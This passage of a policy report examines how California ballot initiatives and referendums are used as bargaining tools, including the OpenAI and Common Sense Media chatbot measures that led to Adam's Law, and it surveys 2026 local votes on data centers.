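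Mactaggart offered to withdraw his initiative if the legislature passed a similar bill, AB 375. Manatt's *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative* explains that he had until June 28, when the state certified measures for the ballot, and that legislators had to publish the bill at least 72 hours before voting on it. They passed it a few hours before the deadline, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill became the California Consumer Privacy Act.

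The bill was weaker than the initiative, and the legislature could amend it like any other statute. The companies were choosing between a privacy law they could lobby to change and one they probably could not. Legislators began publishing amendments soon afterward. IAPP reports that Mactaggart and his colleagues had expected this and accepted it in exchange for a certain win.

### Suspending a law until the vote

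The fast-food industry used a veto referendum to gain time. In September 2022, Newsom signed AB 257, which created a council that could set working conditions at fast-food chains with at least 100 locations nationwide. The council could have raised the minimum wage at those chains to as much as $22 an hour in 2023, when the state minimum was $15.50. A restaurant coalition submitted a petition against the law and sued to stop it from taking effect on January 1 while officials checked the signatures. A judge granted the request, according to San José Spotlight. The petition then qualified, which put the law on hold until November 2024.

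The unions answered with their own threats. They sponsored AB 1228, a bill to make companies like McDonald's liable for labor violations by the independent owners of their franchises. KQED reported that Democratic legislators also restored money for a long-dormant state commission with power over wages in many industries. After that, the chains would not have returned to their old position even if they had won at the ballot.

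Both sides settled in September 2023. Under the terms in the National Restaurant Association's *Term Sheet* (2023), the industry would withdraw its referendum, and the legislature would repeal AB 257, delete the franchise liability provisions and remove the commission's funding. Workers at chains with more than 60 locations would earn at least $20 an hour from April 2024, and a new council would have equal numbers of employer and employee representatives. The trade magazine QSR estimated that the deal prevented a campaign that could have cost more than $100 million.

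Workers got a guaranteed raise instead of a council that might have granted one, and the new wage also covered some chains too small for AB 257. But the raise came 15 months after AB 257 was due to take effect. The restaurants would have kept the savings from those months even if they had later lost the vote.

### What a referendum could do to an AI safety law

An AI company could also use a referendum petition to delay a state safety law in California. At the 2026 rate of $15 a signature, the required 546,651 signatures would cost about $8.2 million. If the governor signed the law in September of an election year, the petition would normally qualify too late for that November's ballot. It could then delay a law due to start in January 2029 until November 2030, or by 22 months, unless the state held a special election sooner. If the law cost developers $5 million a month, the delay would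 save them $110 million, even if they ran no campaign and voters kept the law. By the time the law took effect, developers might have replaced the models it was written for.

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have tried this against a state AI safety law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, took effect on schedule in January 2026.

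Legislators have some protection against referendum threats. California's constitution exempts urgency statutes from referendums, though an urgency statute needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Supporters of a suspended law can also propose something its opponents would like even less, as the fast-food unions did. A referendum could also hurt developers by drawing attention to their resistance if the public already wanted stricter rules.

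### Measures that cancel other measures

Building a Better California used the state's rule on conflicting measures against the wealth tax by sponsoring two constitutional amendments. The first, Proposition 42, provided that if it won more votes than a competing measure, it would prevail "in its entirety". The second required audits of new special taxes and treated any tax exempt from the state spending limit, including the wealth tax, as a conflicting measure. According to Ballotpedia's *Two California tax initiatives targeting personal asset taxes and special tax rules*, the audit rules would still take effect if both measures passed and the wealth tax got more votes, but a court later struck down the tax.

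The wealth tax therefore had to win a majority and also get more yes votes than each rival that passed. Voters rejected it, so the clauses never mattered. Proposition 42, one of the rivals, passed with just over 51% of the vote (The Jerusalem Post, *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*). Although the tax that provoked it failed, Proposition 42 will prevent Democrats who disliked Proposition 40's wording from trying a differently written asset tax (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*).

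Some rival measures are retaliatory and do not legally conflict with the first measure. In 2026 the union behind the wealth tax also proposed capping healthcare executives' pay at $450,000. The California Hospital Association responded with an initiative to require healthcare unions to get their members' approval for spending on ballot measures. Both sides withdrew these measures on June 24. By contrast, OpenAI's rival to Common Sense Media's chatbot measure dealt with the same subject.

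### Laws that the legislature can barely amend

The deal a sponsor will accept also depends on how long each kind of law would last. The legislature can rewrite an ordinary bill the following year, but if an initiative has a supermajority amendment clause, the legislature needs a very large majority to change it. In California, a two-thirds clause requires 54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators, so 14 senators can block a change. Under a seven-eighths clause like Proposition 22's, six senators can block one.

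This makes an initiative more valuable to a company than a bill with the same text, so the company should ask for more in exchange for withdrawing it. The clause can also protect a law from the company. Mactaggart gave up some of that protection when he accepted AB 375. In 2020 he returned to the ballot with Proposition 24, which lets a simple majority of the legislature amend it, but only in ways that further its purpose.

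Strict clauses are especially risky when a technology changes quickly. Suppose an initiative required safety tests only for AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less, the tests would not cover them, and a company with the support of six senators could stop the legislature from lowering the threshold. An initiative written by safety advocates could have the same problem if it required a test that researchers later found useless. In a 2018 JD Supra commentary, lawyers similarly argued for passing the privacy bill instead of the initiative because digital media keeps evolving. The argument is sound, although it also suited businesses that hoped to weaken the law. A clause like Proposition 24's reduces the problem, but courts may have to decide whether a change furthers the initiative's purpose.

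### California's reforms and the case for bargaining

Until 2014, sponsors in California could withdraw an initiative only before they filed their signatures. That year, SB 1253 moved the deadline to certification. It also made it a crime for sponsors to seek money or anything else of value for withdrawing an initiative after filing, according to Capitol Weekly's *California Legislature can negotiate measures off the ballot*. Sponsors may still withdraw an initiative in exchange for legislation, even legislation worth hundreds of millions of dollars to them.

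A 2023 law, AB 421, let sponsors withdraw veto referendums as well, and the fast-food referendum was the first withdrawn under it. The law also replaced "yes" and "no" on referendum ballots with "keep the law" and "overturn the law", and it listed the petition's top three funders in the official voter guide. These changes make a referendum easier to understand, but a referendum still suspends the law it challenges. Only California, Colorado, Idaho and Nevada let sponsors withdraw qualified initiatives, according to Ballotpedia's *States where qualified ballot initiatives can be withdrawn*.

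Darrell Steinberg, the state senator who wrote SB 1253, argued that late withdrawals allow "reasoned compromise". Initiatives are often badly drafted, and voters can't amend them. A deal lets legislators correct mistakes and hear from people whom the sponsor ignored. In 2024, for instance, business groups agreed with unions to change a law that lets workers sue over workplace violations, then dropped an initiative to repeal it, according to CalMatters' *Last-minute deal-making on measures*. Consumer Watchdog, which had opposed Uber's 2026 initiative, called the resulting deal fair.

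Senator Joel Anderson, who voted against SB 1253, objected that it would restrict people's ability to put initiatives before voters. That objection is weak for the privacy law, which gave Californians much of what the initiative had promised, but stronger for soda taxes, where cities lost a power so that the state could avoid an unrelated and much larger harm. Legislators also had only days to examine some of these bills. And the bargaining is open mainly to people who can pay for a petition. Mactaggart, a private citizen, was rich enough to finance his own.

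## AI measures in California, 2025 and 2026

In less than a year, OpenAI and Common Sense Media filed rival initiatives on children's use of chatbots, merged them, and then shelved the joint measure in favor of a bill. The bill became Adam's Law in September 2026, and on several disputed points it is stricter than the initiative OpenAI had agreed to. Other sponsors proposed initiatives aimed at AI companies themselves, but these did not reach the ballot either.

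### A veto and two rival initiatives

California's legislature passed two bills in 2025 on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. Governor Newsom signed the narrower one, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies that know a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break every three hours.

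In October 2025 Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, AB 1064, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote and Common Sense Media sponsored. It would have kept companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) quotes Newsom's objection that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

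OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan noted in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) that less than a day after the veto, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults.

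Common Sense Media turned to a ballot initiative, which a governor cannot veto. The California Kids AI Safety Act would have kept children away from AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk," including certain companion chatbots, according to the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025). Both the state and private individuals could have sought monetary awards, and schools would have had to ban internet-enabled devices during lessons, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025).

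OpenAI responded with its own initiative on December 5. *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) repeats the provisions of SB 243, including the right of anyone injured by a violation to sue for at least $1,000. Its stated purpose was to ensure that SB 243 took effect as intended. But SB 243 was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, so the initiative would hardly have changed companies' duties.

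OpenAI's initiative would also have required a two-thirds vote of the legislature to amend the rules, and allowed only amendments that furthered the initiative's purposes. If voters had also passed the Common Sense measure, which OpenAI's text mentioned by name, the one with fewer yes votes would have been void. Common Sense's initiative had a similar conflict clause, so the clause alone isn't evidence of bad faith. But because OpenAI's text mostly restated existing law, the clause gave the company a way to defeat stricter rules without campaigning against child safety. In his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, Senator Steve Padilla accused the company of trying to "hijack" his law.

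Neither side could be sure of winning. In a summer 2025 survey, 46% of Californians were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43% were not (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*, 2025). Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said his group's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections. Both results could be accurate, because people who aren't worried about their own families may still want rules for companies.

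A state law on child safety was also less likely than other state AI laws to face a federal challenge. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to start legal challenges to state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, but Klaus and colleagues note that the order suggested leaving child safety to the states.

### The merger of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint initiative, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Its text had been filed on January 8 as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, shortly before the amendment period was due to end. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author, but because the text was legally an amendment, OpenAI's lawyer, Thomas Hiltachk, remained the official proponent, and OpenAI kept control over whether to proceed.

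OpenAI reportedly pledged at least $10 million. At the going rate of $15 a signature, $10 million would have paid for about 667,000 signatures, which is more than enough to qualify a statute, but would have left almost nothing for advertising.

Common Sense Media gave up its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation, according to CalMatters. It also gave up families' right to sue over violations of the new rules, which only the attorney general would enforce, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*. OpenAI accepted age estimation, annual risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and a ban on targeted advertising to children, none of which were in its December measure.

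Chris Lehane, a former Airbnb strategist who led OpenAI's global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers. OpenAI needed that credibility because it faced several lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for users' delusions or suicides. From the start, the sponsors were open to getting a law through either the ballot or the legislature. Steyer told reporters that ideally the legislature would quickly pass a similar law and save them the cost of a campaign.

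The initiative proposed a statute. CalMatters mistakenly reported that it would amend the state constitution, and Padilla objected to it on that ground, but the filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), amends only the Business and Professions Code. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) calls it a "proposed statutory initiative", and the official title in Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* ends with "Initiative statute". The initiative therefore needed 546,651 signatures, not the 874,641 that CalMatters reported.

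Padilla was still right that the measure would be harder to change than a bill, because it had the same supermajority amendment clause as OpenAI's December measure. The requirement that amendments further the measure's purposes could have been a bigger obstacle than the two-thirds vote, since the Senate later passed Adam's Law by 39–0. A company challenging a costly new restriction in court could have cited the measure's opening declarations, which praise an approach that "supports economic progress".

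### Objections from other child safety groups

On February 4, the leaders of eight advocacy groups wrote to the chairs of the legislative committees that handle AI bills. They objected mainly to the definition of "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) argued that this left out mental and emotional distress, although companies' risk assessments and safeguards depended on the definition.

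This objection was largely sound. A company could have found that its chatbot made children severely depressed and still reported no "child safety risk", as long as physical injury wasn't foreseeable. But separate provisions, which the definition did not limit, required companies to take reasonable steps against content that promoted eating disorders and against chatbots that encouraged emotional dependence or isolation from family and friends.

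The letter also objected to the limits on enforcement. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or false information. Families would have kept their right to sue under SB 243's original provisions, and individuals could still have sought damages under other state laws. Bennett and colleagues believed the measure would broadly prevent class actions. The text does not explicitly ban them, but it protects only suits that people bring "in an individual capacity", and a company could have argued that this wording excluded class actions.

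The letter's other complaints were weaker. It claimed that a company would have to alert parents only if its system was certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, when the text requires only a "material risk". It also suggested that OpenAI might escape the limits on selling children's data because it was a nonprofit, but California and Delaware had already agreed to let the company restructure as a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. The full audit reports would have been confidential, as the letter complained, but the measure required high-level summaries to be public within 90 days.

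John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, was also unhappy that Common Sense Media had left out the groups it worked with on earlier bills when it negotiated with OpenAI. He said advocates usually start with an extremely strong measure and use it to bargain with the legislature, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Common Sense Media answered that this measure would be the country's strongest law on AI and young people, but it did not directly address the letter's objections.

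The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on February 10, and the sponsors shelved it that month but did not withdraw it. On March 18, more than two dozen organizations asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative and dissolve its ballot committee. Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of those groups, said OpenAI had $10 million in the committee and was using the initiative "as a threat they're leaving on the table", according to Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*.

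### How Adam's Law differs from the initiatives

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI supported the bill, which the legislature passed on August 31, 2026, and Newsom signed on September 10. Most of its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027.

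The table compares OpenAI's December measure and the merged measure with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Issue | OpenAI's December 2025 measure | Merged measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | None; duties to minors apply when the company knows a user's age | Companies estimate age themselves or use a signal from the device or app store | Companies use state age-check rules, starting with the device or app store signal, or protect all users as children |
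| Harm covered | Suicide and self-harm content; sexually explicit material for minors | Mainly significant physical injury, with separate rules on some harmful content | Physical and financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious privacy intrusions and illegal discrimination |
| Independent audits | None | Every year | By January 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
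| Private lawsuits | Anyone injured by a violation | Not for the new duties | Children harmed by violations of the main safety duties, or their parents |
| State penalties | None specified | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Later amendment | Two-thirds vote, and only to further its purposes | Same | Simple majority |

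The final law adopts the critics' position on emotional harm and lets families sue. They can sue over violations of the crisis protocol, the default settings and the rules on what chatbots may tell children, including advertising in chats, but not over violations of the rules on audits or the sale of children's data. A claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. Local prosecutors can also seek penalties, a power the merged measure had left to the attorney general.

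Adam's Law sets lighter audit requirements for companies than the initiative would have. It requires audits half as often, and the attorney general can get the full report only "for cause", whereas the initiative would have sent every report to that office. Companies must still publish a high-level summary.

Some of the new chatbot rules are much more specific than anything in the initiative. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child or using excessive flattery.

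When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law lets a chatbot company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, instead reports that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

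If the company notifies a parent, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant chat records for at least three years. Families have used such records as evidence against AI companies, and Billen had feared that the merged measure's provisions on encrypted content would keep the records out of court.

### How far the ballot threat shaped the law

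The initiative influenced the text of Adam's Law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill sought "to build on the framework proposed in the initiative". Both texts include age checks, risk assessments, crisis protocols, parental controls and audits, and some passages are nearly identical. For example, both require companies to stop chatbots from asking children for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also described SB 1119 as building on its work on the initiative.

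But lawmakers can borrow from a useful draft even if they don't fear a vote on it. In his veto message, Newsom had promised a new bill before OpenAI filed anything, and Padilla announced further chatbot legislation in December 2025. The main source for the claim that OpenAI used the initiative to steer legislators is Billen, who was campaigning against the initiative. If lawmakers did yield to the threat, the resulting law was stricter than the initiative on harm, lawsuits and penalties.

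The dates also make a large effect on the final negotiations less likely. The state recommended submitting signatures by April 17 for the random-sample check, and June 25 was the last day to qualify for the November ballot. After that, the petition could have led only to a vote in 2028, and its 180 days to gather signatures ran out in early August.

Companies won several concessions after the June deadline. The bill that the Assembly committee considered on July 1 included annual audits, punitive damages and a 12-hour deadline for notifying parents, but the final version had none of these. Politico, as cited by Gizmodo, reported that the legislature narrowed families' right to sue on the Friday before the final vote. Altman reportedly contacted Newsom about the bill, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week. It is unclear whether Altman influenced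 the amendments.

Ordinary lobbying explains these late changes better than the initiative does. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI's Ann O'Leary worked with the bill's authors and that the talks were sometimes tense. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Forlini writes that Anthropic successfully negotiated to be left out of the bill because the company doesn't allow users under 18. Under the final text, any company that excludes children avoids most of the duties but must still check ages and publish how it does so.

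The threat of a vote probably had a clearer effect on OpenAI than on the legislature. In December 2025 the company proposed to keep existing law. Five weeks later, with Common Sense Media's stricter initiative still pending, it agreed to audits, age checks and limits on advertising. LAist reported that some advocates thought OpenAI feared an outright ban on children's use. The lawsuits and Newsom's promise of a new bill also put pressure on the company, so the rival initiative may not be the only reason it agreed.

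OpenAI also gained from the switch to a bill, because a simple majority of the legislature can amend the resulting law, just as it could amend the privacy law that Alastair Mactaggart accepted in 2018. In a letter to Newsom supporting SB 1119, O'Leary looked forward to opportunities to "improve key provisions" as the state carries out the law. Child safety groups can also ask for stricter rules if they find new harms.

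### Proposals aimed at AI companies

Other proposed initiatives would have affected OpenAI's ownership and its freedom to build models. CalMatters described three of them in January 2026. One would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of an AI model if commissioners suspected a catastrophic risk to Californians. The other two would have required nonprofits that become for-profit companies, as OpenAI had planned to do, to devote all their assets to benefiting humanity. A commission with the power to shut down AI models would have overseen these organizations. One of the two initiatives would also have let the commission revoke a conversion.

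OpenAI had much more to lose from these proposals than from rules on children's accounts. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed it to restructure after it agreed to put roughly 25% of its assets into a nonprofit. A requirement to dedicate all its assets would have threatened investors' claims on the rest.

Alexander Oldham filed two proposals aimed at AI companies. OpenAI complained about them to the FPPC, the state's campaign finance regulator. The company suspected that Oldham had hidden backers and that a competitor might be involved. Anthropic, a rival developer, denied involvement. Oldham withdrew his proposals, citing intimidation.

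Neither the complaint nor the withdrawal shows who, if anyone, was behind him. Voters have good reason to want to know whether a competitor is paying for a measure that could break up a company. But a complaint from a company as rich as OpenAI could discourage someone acting alone, who would have to answer it at his own expense.

The name on either filing reveals little about who is behind the measure. Hiltachk's letter submitting OpenAI's December measure identified him as the proponent and a registered voter but did not mention OpenAI. In this case, however, OpenAI had publicly announced its role.

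Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sponsored another measure. Ramarao is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who publicly accused the company of violating copyright before he died in 2024. The measure apparently never reached the ballot. Only 19% of the 2,152 California initiatives submitted since 1911 have collected enough signatures to qualify, according to Klaus and colleagues. Sponsors who want to try again in 2028 will need a new petition, which would cost at least $8 million to circulate at 2026 prices.

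## Local votes on data centers in 2026

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI models. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to invest more than $700 billion in US data centers in 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Many of the towns where developers wanted to build data centers held votes on them. By November 13, voters had decided 47 local measures and sided against data centers on 46 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). These are the most direct votes Americans have cast on the AI industry, though they concerned its buildings rather than its models.

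### What was on the ballot and how it got there

Local governments control zoning and often offer tax breaks, so residents can obstruct a data center without any new law on AI. Some of the 2026 measures wrote a ban into the city charter, which a later council cannot change on its own. Residents also used veto referendums to challenge councils' rezoning decisions. Other measures required a public vote before a city could approve a very large project or a special tax district to help pay for one. Advisory questions let residents express their views to officials through a nonbinding vote.

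Citizen petitions put more than half of the November measures on the ballot, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). These petitions needed far fewer signatures than a statewide initiative does. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer had proposed an $8 billion data center on the site of a demolished General Motors plant. Opponents needed 3,915 signatures to force a vote on whether to require public approval. The clerk certified 3,927, 12 more than the minimum, according to Ballotpedia News' *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval*.

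In a small city, a dispute over one word can decide whether a vote takes place. In July 2026, residents of Trenton, Ohio, petitioned for a charter ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. The petition needed signatures from 10% of the city's "electors". Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* reports that it had 336 valid signatures, that 1,277 people had voted in the previous city election, and that Trenton had 8,197 registered voters. The petition therefore needed 128 signatures if "electors" meant people who had voted in that election, but 820 if it meant all registered voters. The city council rejected the petition, but the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously ordered the city to hold the vote, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

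Other petitions never reached the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes one in Marana, Arizona, where the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petition sheets lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, opponents who thought the city's data center ordinance was too weak petitioned against it, and the council repealed the ordinance instead of holding a vote. The mayor said the council could pass a new version at its next meeting, whereas the petition would have suspended the old one for five months.

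### Port Washington and the Ohio petition

The year's first vote took place on April 7 in Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb where Vantage Data Centers planned a campus with President Trump's support. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 (66%) for an initiative that requires a public vote before the city creates a tax incremental district worth about $10 million or more. In such a district, a city pays for roads, sewers and other works and recovers the money from the extra property tax from the new development.

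The Wisconsin referendum restricts future projects, not the Vantage campus, and its backers hoped opponents elsewhere would copy it, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). The requirement also covers large tax districts for factories or housing, and business groups challenged it in court. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, went further and banned data centers permanently.

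In March, the volunteer group Conserve Ohio proposed an amendment to the Ohio constitution that would have banned new data centers with a peak load above 25 megawatts, a limit most modern ones exceed. The group needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties. The state ballot board cleared the petition on April 2, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). That left 90 days, so the volunteers needed about 4,600 valid signatures a day.

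The Ohio group seeking a permanent ban on data centers gave up on the 2026 ballot on June 22 and said it would aim for 2027 (Henry, 2026, *Data center ban won't be on fall ballot*). At California's 2026 rate of $15 a signature, a petition firm would have charged about $6.2 million to collect the minimum number of signatures. The group lacked time and money, but it may have had enough voter support. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Persuading voters to put a permanent ban in the constitution would be harder.

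No state voted directly on data centers in 2026. California's Proposition 45, the failed initiative to limit environmental reviews, came closest. Law360's *Data Centers Loom Large In Calif. Ballot Initiative Debate* reports that its supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the measure would apply to data centers.

### The results of November 3

Voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 local measures they decided on November 3, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures.

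| Proposal | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5: three in Ohio, one each in California and Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large facilities only | 12: eight in Ohio, three in Kansas, one in Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3, all in Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2, both in Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Public vote on very large projects | 2: Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
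| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1: Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory question against data centers | 2, both in Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory question in favor of data centers | 7: five in Illinois, one each in New Jersey and Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezoning for a data center | 4, all in Wilmington, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission to build in one area | 1: Boulder City, Nevada | Rejected |
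| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1: Ashville, Ohio | Rejected |
| Stricter reviews of large projects | 1: Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

The result was somewhat narrower than the total of 40 suggests. Nine of those measures were advisory, and Wilmington's four votes all concerned land for the same $6 billion project. Some of the binding measures also had a narrow reach. Boulder City's *Ballot Question 1 Explanation and Digest* stated that the question would affect data centers only in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area, not elsewhere in the city.

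Reports differ on how many states voted. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen, but Bonatesta's list for November 3 has ten: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ruddock links to Ballotpedia's page for the whole year, so the higher number may include states that voted on other dates. The number of measures also depends on the definition. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reports that Redbud Consulting counted 45, again with Harwood as the only exception.

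Most of the votes were not close. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across all the measures sided against data centers. Conserve Ohio turned to local charters after its statewide petition stalled, and all ten charter amendments it supported passed. One of its founders told Ruddock that the restrictions in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton each won more than 70% of the vote.

Meta plans a $1 billion data center in Piqua, Ohio, of up to 1.4 gigawatts, which is 56 times the limit in Trenton's ban. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Piqua residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

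Opposition extended beyond towns with a measure on the ballot. An NBC News exit poll, which Stanciuc cites, found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data center in their community. That is close to the 77% who voted against data centers in local measures, although many poll respondents had no actual project to consider.

### Harwood and Clarksville

Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, rejected its measure by 325 votes to 105. The proposal would have required independent reviews, public hearings and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. It would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the result was not a verdict on data centers, because the rules would also have covered other businesses and cost the city too much (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by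 voting in favor of data centers*).

The industry won again on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where residents had petitioned against two city ordinances on financing for a Serverfarm data center. Voters upheld the city's power to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for the project (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Including Clarksville's two measures, 46 of the year's 49 have gone against data centers. Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts on December 15.

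Both towns already had a data center under construction, and neither was voting directly on whether to stop it. Residents may therefore have seen less point in voting against the industry's position, though voters in Port Washington, which also had a project under way, chose to restrict future ones.

### The industry's case

Developers promise jobs and tax revenue, and their supporters argue that the United States needs the computing capacity to stay ahead of China in AI. Trump said if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big data center. Building trades unions also want them built, and Levy reports that their members often turn up at council meetings to answer complaints, which technology executives rarely do. In Janesville, the developer had also offered to clean up a contaminated site that had stood empty for years. A local electricians' union leader told PBS that he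 wanted a project there that would add to the tax base and employ people.

The tax argument for data centers is usually stronger than the one about permanent jobs. In Cassville, Wisconsin, an anonymous developer proposed a billion-dollar project that would have taken about 500 acres and created 50 jobs, or one for every $20 million invested. It would also have brought in more than $5.5 million a year in property tax, a large sum for such a small town. Voters approved a ban 44 to 0, according to Route Fifty's *In rural Wisconsin, a town pushes aside a plan* (2026).

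The argument that more computing power helps the country may be correct and still fail in a local vote. Cassville would share that benefit wherever the data center was built, but would give up land only if it hosted the center. In *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed the statewide ban but blamed the industry for the backlash, citing rushed growth and the shifting of costs to existing electricity customers.

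### General advertising and spending on the measures

Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group tied to the AI super PAC Leading the Future, ran the best-documented campaign for data centers. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reports that the group had about $50 million in cash when it announced the campaign and planned to start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, names the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president among its backers.

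Donnelly and Takver (2026), in *Revealed*, found from broadcasters' filings that the group ordered at least $2.5 million of television advertising in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas between September 7 and October 24. These orders total about a tenth of the group's cash. The Ohio advertisements credited data centers with more than $40 billion of investment and over 95,000 jobs in the state.

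Build American AI described the Ohio advertisements in its filings as "non-candidate issue ads". They ran across the state during a Senate race in which data centers were a major issue, and most Ohioans who saw them had no local measure to vote on. The group also planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. None of this spending was on a particular ballot measure, so the $2.5 million was not the industry's budget for Ohio's 21 measures.

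Spending by developers and utilities on those measures is much less clear. Neither Bonatesta nor Trapnell gives a spending total for any of the 41. Companies may have stayed out deliberately. In June, Sam Bernhardt of the environmental group Food & Water Watch said that a big company trying to decide local elections would face "a lot of blowback", according to Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil*. He was talking about candidates, but the same risk applies to measures. The industry's Data Center Coalition did increase its lobbying spending, from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

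Ruddock writes that the industry's biggest spending "fell flat" in 2026. That may be true of candidate elections and general advertising, but losing a local vote without campaigning does not show that campaigns fail. The strategic spending problem also applies here. If companies stayed out of votes they expected to lose, comparing these defeats with an expensive win like Proposition 22 would exaggerate the effect of spending.

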